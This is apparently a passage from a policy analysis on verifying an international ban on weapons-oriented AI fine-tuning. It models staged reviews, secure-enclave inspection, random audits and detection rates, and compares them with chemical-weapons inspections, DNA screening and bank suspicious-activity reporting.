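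*Fine-tuning blocked* describes a dataset that OpenAI accepted for GPT-3.5 but rejected for several newer models, although the public tool flagged nothing in it. Even approved customers can have their data rejected. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that Microsoft's service had rejected a classifier's data because of 70 violent examples. The classifier needed those examples, and Ayala's organisation already had permission to change the content filters on its finished models.

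Occasionally a customer gives a figure. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, one user counted about 100 wrongly blocked images in 22,000, or roughly 0.5 percent. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff acknowledged that the system sometimes blocks images by mistake. The cost can be hard to establish. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 complained that OpenAI had refused a $500 job on a small programming language as "harassment", then learned from support that the failed job had cost nothing. New attempts had been stuck at file checking for a week, which sounds more like a software error than a refusal.

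These are one-sided accounts from people annoyed enough to complain, so we can't use them to estimate the share of lawful jobs that providers stop. They do show the harm a false flag causes when the check halts the work and nobody answers appeals. If inspectors wrongly flagged 30,000 runs a year and held each one for three weeks, about 1,700 lawful runs would be waiting at any time. An agreement could avoid most of this harm by letting flagged runs continue during the review, at least where one missed run could not do catastrophic damage.

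### Inspection inside a sealed environment

Software could also read the data where no person can see it. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how two parties that distrust each other could use one. The enclave loads a program, and the chip signs a statement identifying what was loaded. Both parties check this statement against the program they agreed on. The developer then sends in an encrypted model, and the auditor sends in encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result, but neither party sees what the other sent.

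A hospital could submit its training data and fine-tuned weights in the same way, and inspectors could submit a classifier with a secret list of warning signs. The enclave would release only the verdict. If the classifier was an agent like Egler and colleagues', the language model behind it would also have to run inside the enclave, or the patient records would go to an outside AI company.

Parts of this already work. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tested an open model on a set of biology questions inside a secure enclave on Nvidia H100 hardware. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, used unpublished questions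 and never saw the model's weights, while Google DeepMind never saw the questions or answers. Both pilots tested finished models, which is easier than judging whether a training set is meant for weapons.

The overhead of using an enclave has fallen quickly. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer Nvidia chips have built-in enclaves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured a slowdown of under 1 percent for well-configured work on one chip and 10 to 13 percent for training on eight. Less careful set-ups lose more performance. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports a loss of about 10 percent on one Blackwell chip and 26 percent on a faster one, because a faster chip spends a larger share of its time moving data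 in and out of the enclave.

A verdict on a dataset is useful only if the run used that dataset. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can check this. It was designed to let customers verify that a cloud company had trained their model as agreed. During training, the company records fingerprints of the data and of the model's intermediate states. Afterwards, an enclave repeats randomly chosen pieces of the calculation and compares the results. In one test, checking a tenth of the relevant pieces gave a 97.8 percent chance of detecting that a tenth of the training examples had been replaced.

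Recording the fingerprints made training language models 11 to 36 percent slower. It also took at least 179 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 examples with a 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, ten passes through EdgeRunner's 1.6 million records would fill about 1.4 million gigabytes. Recording a hospital's run would be manageable but still inconvenient.

Trust is a bigger obstacle than money. Both sides must trust the company that made the enclave, because the company's key signs the statement about what the chip loaded. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several companies' hardware so that each side can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave would be enough to expose the data. The owner must also trust the inspectors' program and would want to read it first, but the inspectors might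 refuse if their list of warning signs was classified.

Rival states would find this especially hard, because a Chinese laboratory has little reason to trust an American chip with its secrets, and American inspectors would be just as wary of a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips. One alternative they discuss is a small computing cluster that both sides have examined and can guard together, but they caution that many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them. Nobody would build such a cluster to check small users, such as a hospital with three runs.

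Sealed inspection is still content inspection, because software examines the data. A company worried about trade secrets might accept it because no outsider would read its files. A state guarding military secrets probably would not, at least for its own laboratories. It would have to put the secrets into a machine it did not fully control, and even a one-word verdict could confirm that a programme existed.

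The main benefit for civilian owners is that far fewer would have to show their data to a person. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, 30,000 lawful runs a year would need a further look instead of 3 million. If the Aarau hospital's run were one of the 30,000, the inspectors would still have to find out why the software had flagged it and might have to ask for the patient records.

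## Putting the selectors together in a staged review

A sequence of cheap checks could reduce 3 million lawful runs to about 16,000 without anyone looking at their content, and fewer than forty people could review that many in a year. But on plausible assumptions, the reviewers would then want on-site inspections of 332 runs, 315 of them lawful. An automated content check before the human review would cut the 332 to 30, nearly half of them prohibited. With or without the content check, the process would miss more than 80 of the 100 weapons-oriented runs, mostly because those runs used unmonitored chips.

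### What counts as manageable

Reviewers' time is the easiest burden to calculate. At four hours a flag, 30,000 flags take 120,000 hours, or about 67 person-years of 1,800 hours each. Banks employ far more people for similar work. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of American banks, found over 14,000 employees working against money laundering and sanctions violations. These employees reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017, so they spent at most about 1.6 hours on the average alert.

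Arms-control inspectorates are much smaller. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported 3,530 inspector-days for 2024, or about 16 person-years in the field (OPCW, 2025). A limit of 100 person-years for reviewing fine-tuning runs would be about six times that, but less than 1 percent of the banks' staff, and would be enough to review 45,000 flags.

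The four-hour assumption could be badly wrong. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a survey in which banks spent 21.41 hours on each report they filed, while the American regulator had estimated 1.98. Filing a report takes longer than clearing an alert, but if each flag on a fine-tuning run took 21 hours, 30,000 flags would need 350 person-years.

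Delay matters more to lawful users than the inspectors' budget does. A three-day hold would last 100 times as long as the median lawful run, so most runs should continue during the review. Reviewers also need spare capacity. If they could clear 30,000 flags a year and received 33,000, they would have a backlog of 3,000 after a year, and a new flag would wait more than a month.

Accusations between governments are the hardest part to keep manageable. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" in any other, as a United Nations paper explains. Demanding one amounts to a public statement of distrust, and no state did so in 2024. A treaty seems unlikely to survive hundreds a year, especially if nearly all found nothing.

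In the example below, a regime counts as manageable if it needs at most 100 person-years of work, lets lawful runs continue and closes most cases within a week. It must also require no more than ten challenge inspections a year, about half of which find a violation. The limits on inspections are political judgments, and negotiators could reasonably choose others.

### The sequence without a content check

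We assume that 70 percent of lawful runs use monitored chips but only 50 percent of weapons-oriented runs do, since a weapons developer has more reason to use its own hardware.

The next stage clears every run below $10^{18}$ FLOP, which removes half of the lawful runs from review. We assume it also removes 10 percent of weapons-oriented runs, rather than the earlier 2 percent, to allow for small image models.

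The organisation and base-model stage keeps a run if its owner is on the military list or if it starts from a biological model. The list covers 60 percent of weapons-oriented runs and 0.5 percent of lawful ones, as before. Including runs that start from biological models adds another 2 percent of weapons-oriented runs and 1 percent of lawful ones.

Human reviewers then examine contracts, purchases and the declared purpose, and question the owner, but do not see the data or the model. In this example, they refer 60 percent of the prohibited runs and 2 percent of the lawful ones for inspection. These rates are guesses, because nobody has measured how well reviewers do this. Each challenge inspection takes ten people a working week, or 400 hours in total. The example also uses the generous assumption that inspectors always reach the right answer.

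| Stage | Share kept: lawful | Share kept: weapons-oriented | Lawful runs left | Weapons-oriented runs left | Precision | Staff hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All runs | – | – | 3,000,000 | 100 | 0.003% | – |
| On monitored chips | 70% | 50% | 2,100,000 | 50 | 0.002% | – |
| At least $10^{18}$ FLOP | 50% | 90% | 1,050,000 | 45 | 0.004% | – |
| Listed organisation or biological model | 1.5% | 62% | 15,750 | 28 | 0.2% | – |
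| Human review | 2% | 60% | 315 | 17 | 5% | 63,000 |
| Challenge inspection of every remaining run | 0% | 100% | 0 | 17 | 100% | 133,000 |

The human review would take 35 person-years, which is well within the limit. But inspecting all 332 runs that remain would bring the total to 109 person-years and require 33 times as many challenge inspections as the limit allows. If inspectors picked ten of the 332 at random, they would find one prohibited run every two years on average.

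This sequence doesn't avoid content inspection either. To settle a case, on-site inspectors would have to open the training data or test the model, and 315 of the 332 owners would be showing their files to foreigners needlessly.

Biological models account for 10,500 of the 15,750 lawful runs that reach human review, and for only about one of the 28 prohibited ones. Dropping the rule that sends them to review would save 42,000 hours a year but would risk missing a biological weapons run. Inspectors could instead keep a separate budget for biological models.

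The table also assumes the stages are independent. Listed organisations probably train larger models than hobbyists, so clearing small runs would remove fewer than half of their lawful runs. If it removed none, the list would send 10,500 lawful runs to human review instead of 5,250.

### The same sequence with a content check

Software could check the content of the 15,778 runs before any person reviews them. The table uses the 56.2 percent detection rate and 1 percent false positive rate of Egler and colleagues' auditing agent with all its tools. Reviewers see what led the agent to flag a run, so the example assumes that they recognise 90 percent of the prohibited runs it flags. It also assumes that they refer 10 percent of the flagged lawful runs for inspection, instead of 2 percent, because those runs look suspicious.

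| Stage | Share kept: lawful | Share kept: weapons-oriented | Lawful runs left | Weapons-oriented runs left | Precision | Staff hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Listed organisation or biological model | – | – | 15,750 | 28 | 0.2% | – |
| Automated content check | 1% | 56% | 158 | 16 | 9% | – |
| Human review | 10% | 90% | 16 | 14 | 47% | 700 |
| Challenge inspection of every remaining run | 0% | 100% | 0 | 14 | 100% | 12,000 |

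Staff hours fall from 196,000 to about 12,700, or seven person-years. Thirty cases is still three times the limit on challenge inspections, but inspecting ten at random would find four or five prohibited runs. Several of the 14 prohibited runs might also belong to one project, which a single inspection could expose.

The staged review requires software to read the data behind 15,750 lawful runs, ideally inside a sealed environment. People would see the suspicious parts of 158 of them. The stages for size and organisation mainly limit how many people have to expose their data. If inspectors dropped those stages and ran the content check on every monitored run, they would find 28 prohibited runs at the content stage instead of 16, but they would have to read the data behind 2.1 million lawful runs and review 21,000 false flags.

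The 47 percent precision figure excludes the 300 lawful runs a year that, in the earlier example, no expert could tell apart from weapons work. If all of these runs came from listed organisations or biological models, about 53 would reach the last stage, and precision would drop to 17 percent. They may well come from those sources, because drug companies and arms makers are the most likely to own such data.

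### What happens if the assumptions change

The next table varies the number of weapons-oriented runs and the share that take place on monitored chips. Everything else stays the same, including the 70 percent coverage of lawful runs. Each entry gives the prohibited runs among all the cases reviewers refer for inspection.

| Weapons-oriented runs a year | Share on monitored chips | Without a content check | With a content check |
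|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50% | 2 of 317 (0.5%) | 1 of 17 (8%) |
| 100 | 20% | 7 of 322 (2%) | 6 of 21 (26%) |
| 100 | 50% | 17 of 332 (5%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| 100 | 90% | 30 of 345 (9%) | 25 of 41 (62%) |
| 1,000 | 50% | 167 of 482 (35%) | 141 of 157 (90%) |

With only ten prohibited runs a year, even the version with a content check would produce about 16 wrong accusations for every one or two correct ones. With 1,000 prohibited runs, a high share of accusations would be correct, but there would be far more violations than ten inspections could handle.

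Coverage matters more than any later stage. In the central case with a content check, the review misses 86 of the 100 weapons-oriented runs: 50 because they use unmonitored chips, 17 at the organisation stage, 12 at the content check, five because they are small and two at human review. A better content check could recover at most 12 of these, whereas raising coverage from 50 to 90 percent would bring 40 more runs under monitoring.

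Coverage of data centres may improve. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. They expect that even then, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons themselves only to a limited degree. A fine-tuning ban depends on verifying both, because the computation may be visible in a data centre while the proof of its purpose is on a military base.

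### Random audits

A weapons developer who knows the rules can avoid the military list, use a small model and start from an ordinary base model. Random audits are the best defense against this, because the developer can't lower a monitored run's chance of selection by changing the model or company name.

Suppose inspectors audit $n$ runs chosen at random from $N$, of which $K$ are prohibited. The chance that they draw none of the prohibited ones is approximately

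$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^K.$$

Setting this to one half and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=N\left(1-0.5^{1/K}\right).$$

If 100 of 3 million runs are prohibited, inspectors need about 20,700 audits for an even chance of drawing one. They need about 201,000 if only 10 runs are prohibited, and about 2,080 if 1,000 are. At four hours each, 20,700 audits take 46 person-years and 201,000 take 447.

Auditors may fail to recognise a prohibited run when they draw one. If they used software that detected 56.2 percent of prohibited runs, they would need about 36,900 audits for an even chance of a detection. They also have to inspect the content of runs, since a weapons run by a company with clean records would look lawful on paper. Audits, like the rest of the review, cover only runs on monitored chips. With 50 prohibited runs among the 2.1 million on those chips, an even chance of drawing one takes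 about 28,900 audits.

Audits that find nothing are weak evidence of compliance. If 20,700 audits found no violations, we could be 95 percent confident, by the $3/n$ rule, that fewer than about one run in 6,900 was prohibited. Among 3 million runs a year, there could still be up to about 435 prohibited ones.

Inspectors could also use audits to test the other selectors. They might audit a few thousand runs that the size rule had cleared and a few thousand from organisations not on the list. Finding even one weapons run in either group would be a reason to change the selector that missed it. Auditing lawful runs would also replace the guessed false-positive rates in the tables with measured ones.

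### Deterrence and registered users

Audits may do more by discouraging weapons developers than by catching them. A developer who weighs only gains and losses will avoid a run if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from detection exceeds the gain. With 20,700 audits among 3 million runs, each run has a 0.69 percent chance of selection, so the loss would have to be about 145 times the gain to deter the developer. That risk could deter a cloud customer who might lose access to chips and face prosecution, but probably not a government that wanted better targeting software for a war.

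Auditors are more likely to draw a run from a project that has many. The chance that they draw at least one is 24 percent for a project with 40 runs, like EdgeRunner's, and 2 percent for a project with three. A cautious developer would respond by doing fewer runs and accepting a worse model, which would be a modest success for the agreement.

The staged review with a content check would identify 14 of the 50 prohibited runs on monitored chips, or 28 percent, if inspectors could visit every remaining case. To deter a developer, the loss from being caught would then have to be only about 3.5 times the gain from the run. But developers know whether their chips are monitored, and the chance of detection on unmonitored chips is close to zero. Monitoring would therefore probably push weapons work onto private hardware, where only intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might notice it.

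Lawful users such as hospitals, universities and drug companies could register their owners, chips and usual kinds of work once, and inspectors would then skip the routine review of their runs. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for people who own small amounts of data. These people could state that their data complied with the rules, and the verifier would check the identities of a small sample of them to confirm that they really were small owners.

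Registration would help most with biological models. If registered users owned 80 percent of the 10,500 lawful runs that the biological rule sends to review, inspectors could skip 8,400 of them and more than halve the total. A biological weapons developer might work inside a registered laboratory, so registered users should still face random audits. Auditing 5 percent of those 8,400 runs would add only 420 cases and about 1,700 hours.

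### Chemical plants

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention face a similar problem on a smaller scale, because ordinary chemical plants can make ingredients for weapons. Member states declare their plants, and the inspectors visit a selection of them. The largest group of plants, called "other chemical production facilities", makes organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists of dangerous substances.

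Size is the first criterion. These other plants become open to inspection at 200 tonnes a year, according to *Thresholds*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. For chemicals closer to weapons, the threshold is 10 tonnes, one tonne or even 10 kilograms. A fine-tuning agreement could likewise clear small runs, except those on biological models.

The OPCW selects among the larger plants partly at random, using a method described in its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). A formula scores each plant's relevance to the treaty. Within each country, the OPCW divides the plants it has not yet inspected into three equal pools by score, and about 70 percent of inspections come from the top pool. It then makes a weighted random draw, subject to a limit on inspections per country.

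In the 2022 plan, the most relevant plants made up 22 percent of those open to inspection but received 40 percent of the visits. Such a plant was about 2.4 times as likely as any other to get a visit, a weak preference compared with the likelihood ratio of 120 for the assumed military list. Within a pool, the score made little difference. The OPCW also wants to spread inspections fairly by visiting at least half, and preferably 60 percent, of the countries with eligible sites. This selection may find fewer violations, but governments may accept inspections more readily if they don't look like accusations.

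In 2024, inspectors visited 137 of the 4,441 other plants, or 3 percent, and spent an average of eight inspector-days on each. At that rate, they would visit each plant once every 32 years on average. Auditing 3 percent of fine-tuning runs as thoroughly would take about 3,400 inspectors.

The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections of all kinds that year and recorded no uncertainties. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. Earlier years were similar, with issues from 19 industrial inspections in 2012 (OPCW, 2013), 23 in 2017 (OPCW, 2018) and 13 in 2018 (OPCW, 2019). No state requested a challenge inspection in any of these years.

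We can't count the 11 issues as 11 true flags, because most might be paperwork problems. The results also don't show that every plant was following the rules. If the 200 visits had been a simple random sample, finding no violation would still allow for about 76 violators among the 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection. The system provides routine reassurance and probably deters violations, but there is little public evidence that it finds secret weapons programmes.

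### DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order, by contrast, can screen for dangerous requests by inspecting their content, because each order includes the sequence itself. They compare it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and also check that the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible use for the sequence. Most matches come from lawful customers, such as vaccine developers, so staff have to ask about the project before they fill or refuse the order.

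The companies publish few totals for orders, flags and confirmed misuse, partly because they treat their customers' orders as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how many flags are correct. A fine-tuning agreement that left screening to cloud companies would have the same gap unless it required them to publish these three numbers. A customer can also split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole sequence, and the fine-tuning agreement would have a similar weakness.

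### Suspicious payments

Banks screen populations closer in size to the number of fine-tuning runs worldwide. An American bank must file a suspicious activity report if it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Which transactions get reported depends more on suspicion than on the dollar threshold. Doubling the threshold would have cut these reports by only 21 percent in 2018, compared with 65 percent for the separate reports that banks file on every large cash transaction.

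Bank alerts pass through several stages. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, 16 million alerts led to over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or 4 percent. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of those reports led to questions from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 625 would have led to questions, which may not lead to a conviction.

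FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury office that collects the reports, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year. Of the cases that the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened, 11.7 percent began with a filing from a bank or another reporting business, and 89.3 percent of those began with a suspicious activity report. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates from earlier years that the IRS opened 2,631 cases. That gives

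$$2{,}631\times0.117\times0.893\approx275\ \text{investigations}.$$

Comparing the 275 IRS investigations with the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports gives one investigation for every 17,500 reports. This is fairer than the comparison made by Anthony, a critic of the system at the Cato Institute, who uses all 28.7 million reports, most of which record large cash transactions. But one in 17,500 still understates how useful suspicious activity reports are, because other agencies use them too. FinCEN links them and the cash reports to 5,957 arrests by the FBI, but doesn't say how many of those cases the reports started. Even if a different suspicious activity report had led to each arrest, only about one report in 800 would have led to an arrest.

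Bank records are much more useful once investigators have a suspect. Of the cases the IRS opened, 88.6 percent had a filing on the main subject, but only 11.7 percent began with one. FinCEN can also send a suspect's name to nearly 14,000 financial institutions and ask them to search their accounts. It made 1,065 requests in the year and received 64,259 positive responses. Inspectors who learned of a weapons developer from an informant could send a similar request to every cloud company, which would disturb far fewer lawful users than screening every user.

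The Dutch system resembles the staged review more closely. Banks and other businesses report "unusual" transactions to the government's financial intelligence unit, which analyses them and declares some "suspicious" (FIU-the Netherlands, *Annual report 2025*, 2026). The police and intelligence services get the files only after that. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* counts almost 3.5 million reports for the year, close to the illustrative number of fine-tuning runs, and 118,408 declared suspicious. For 2025, van Raak's *What financial crime as an ecosystem means for compliance* (2026) gives 3 million reports and just over 92,000 declared suspicious.

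| Regime | Selected for a closer look | Known result | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Chemical industry inspections, 2024 | 200 | 11 with issues needing attention | 5.5% |
| American bank alerts, 2017 survey | 16 million | 640,000 reports to the government | 4% |
| Dutch unusual transactions, 2024 | 3.5 million | 118,408 declared suspicious | 3.4% |
| American suspicious activity reports, 2025 | 4.8 million | About 275 IRS investigations | 0.006% |

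None of these results is a proven violation, so the true precision is lower in every row except the last, where other agencies' cases would raise the share. The example assumes that human reviewers refer about 2 percent of cases for inspection, which is not far from the Dutch and American screening rates. Money laundering is much more common than weapons-oriented fine-tuning is likely to be, which should make the banks' task easier.

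More flags do not always lead to more discoveries. Dutch reports rose from over 2 million in 2023 to almost 3.5 million in 2024, while the number declared suspicious fell from 180,578 to 118,408. Thomson Reuters warned in April 2026 that AI agents would help banks file more reports without improving their quality, because banks already would rather report too much than miss something. A cloud company that faced a fine for each missed weapons run, and no penalty for false flags, would also report too much. An agreement should therefore measure providers by both missed runs and false flags.

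### Ambiguous findings

Some inspections will end without an answer. Inspectors might find drone footage of trucks and an old contract with an arms company, but nothing to show whether the model was for traffic surveys or targeting. Someone then has to decide whether this is a violation. The technical staff who selected the run are poorly placed to make that decision, because it may start a dispute between governments.

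In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes a division of labour for an agreement on large training runs. A jointly run technical body would compare chip records with other evidence and ask for access when something looked wrong. Governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be. The same arrangement would suit fine-tuning. The technical body would clear the thousands of routine flags, and governments would decide only on the few that might become accusations.

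Baker and colleagues describe a range of responses short of an accusation. The inspecting side can ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remain, it can sample the suspect organisation's work more heavily, then ask for more detailed test results or let more people examine the data. In an emergency, it can demand that a cluster shut down while the investigation continues. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't avoid punishment for a large violation by spreading it over many doubtful cases.

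Partial penalties make sense only when most referrals are right. In the sequence without a content check, 95 percent of them would punish lawful users. Low precision would also weaken accusations. If inspectors made ten independent challenge inspections at a precision of 5 percent, there would be a 60 percent chance that all ten found nothing. After a year or two of fruitless inspections, the inspected governments would have good reason to refuse further visits, and a real violator could refuse along with them. At a precision of 47 percent, the chance that all ten found nothing would be about one in 600.

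An uncooperative government can leave inspectors' questions unresolved for years. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) says that over 11 years its staff had found gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. They gained a real chance to resolve these only when the Assad government fell in December 2024. Chemical weapons at least leave buildings and residues behind, whereas a fine-tuning run leaves files, which a government can delete before inspectors arrive.

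More technical evidence will not settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley recalls the argument over whether a state could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Muffling was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining risk was too much. Opponents of a fine-tuning agreement could argue the same way about sixteen chips in a basement. Daley recommends that both sides agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, and have a panel they both trust publish the results with uncertainty ranges.

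The test-ban talks of early 1963 show how political the final number can be. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed a yearly quota of on-site inspections, which would also give each side a chance to spy on the other. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical calculation.

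The effect of such a quota would depend heavily on whether the staged review included a content check. Without one, three inspections would have a 14 percent chance of finding at least one prohibited run, and seven would have a 30 percent chance. With one, the chances would be 85 and 99 percent. Negotiators who had already agreed to let software read the data could therefore accept the lower quota with little loss in the chance of detection.

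The 1963 talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required inspections on each other's territory. Negotiators who could not agree on inspecting fine-tuning runs might similarly ban weapons-oriented adaptation only on rented chips, where cloud companies already keep records, exempting each state's own hardware.
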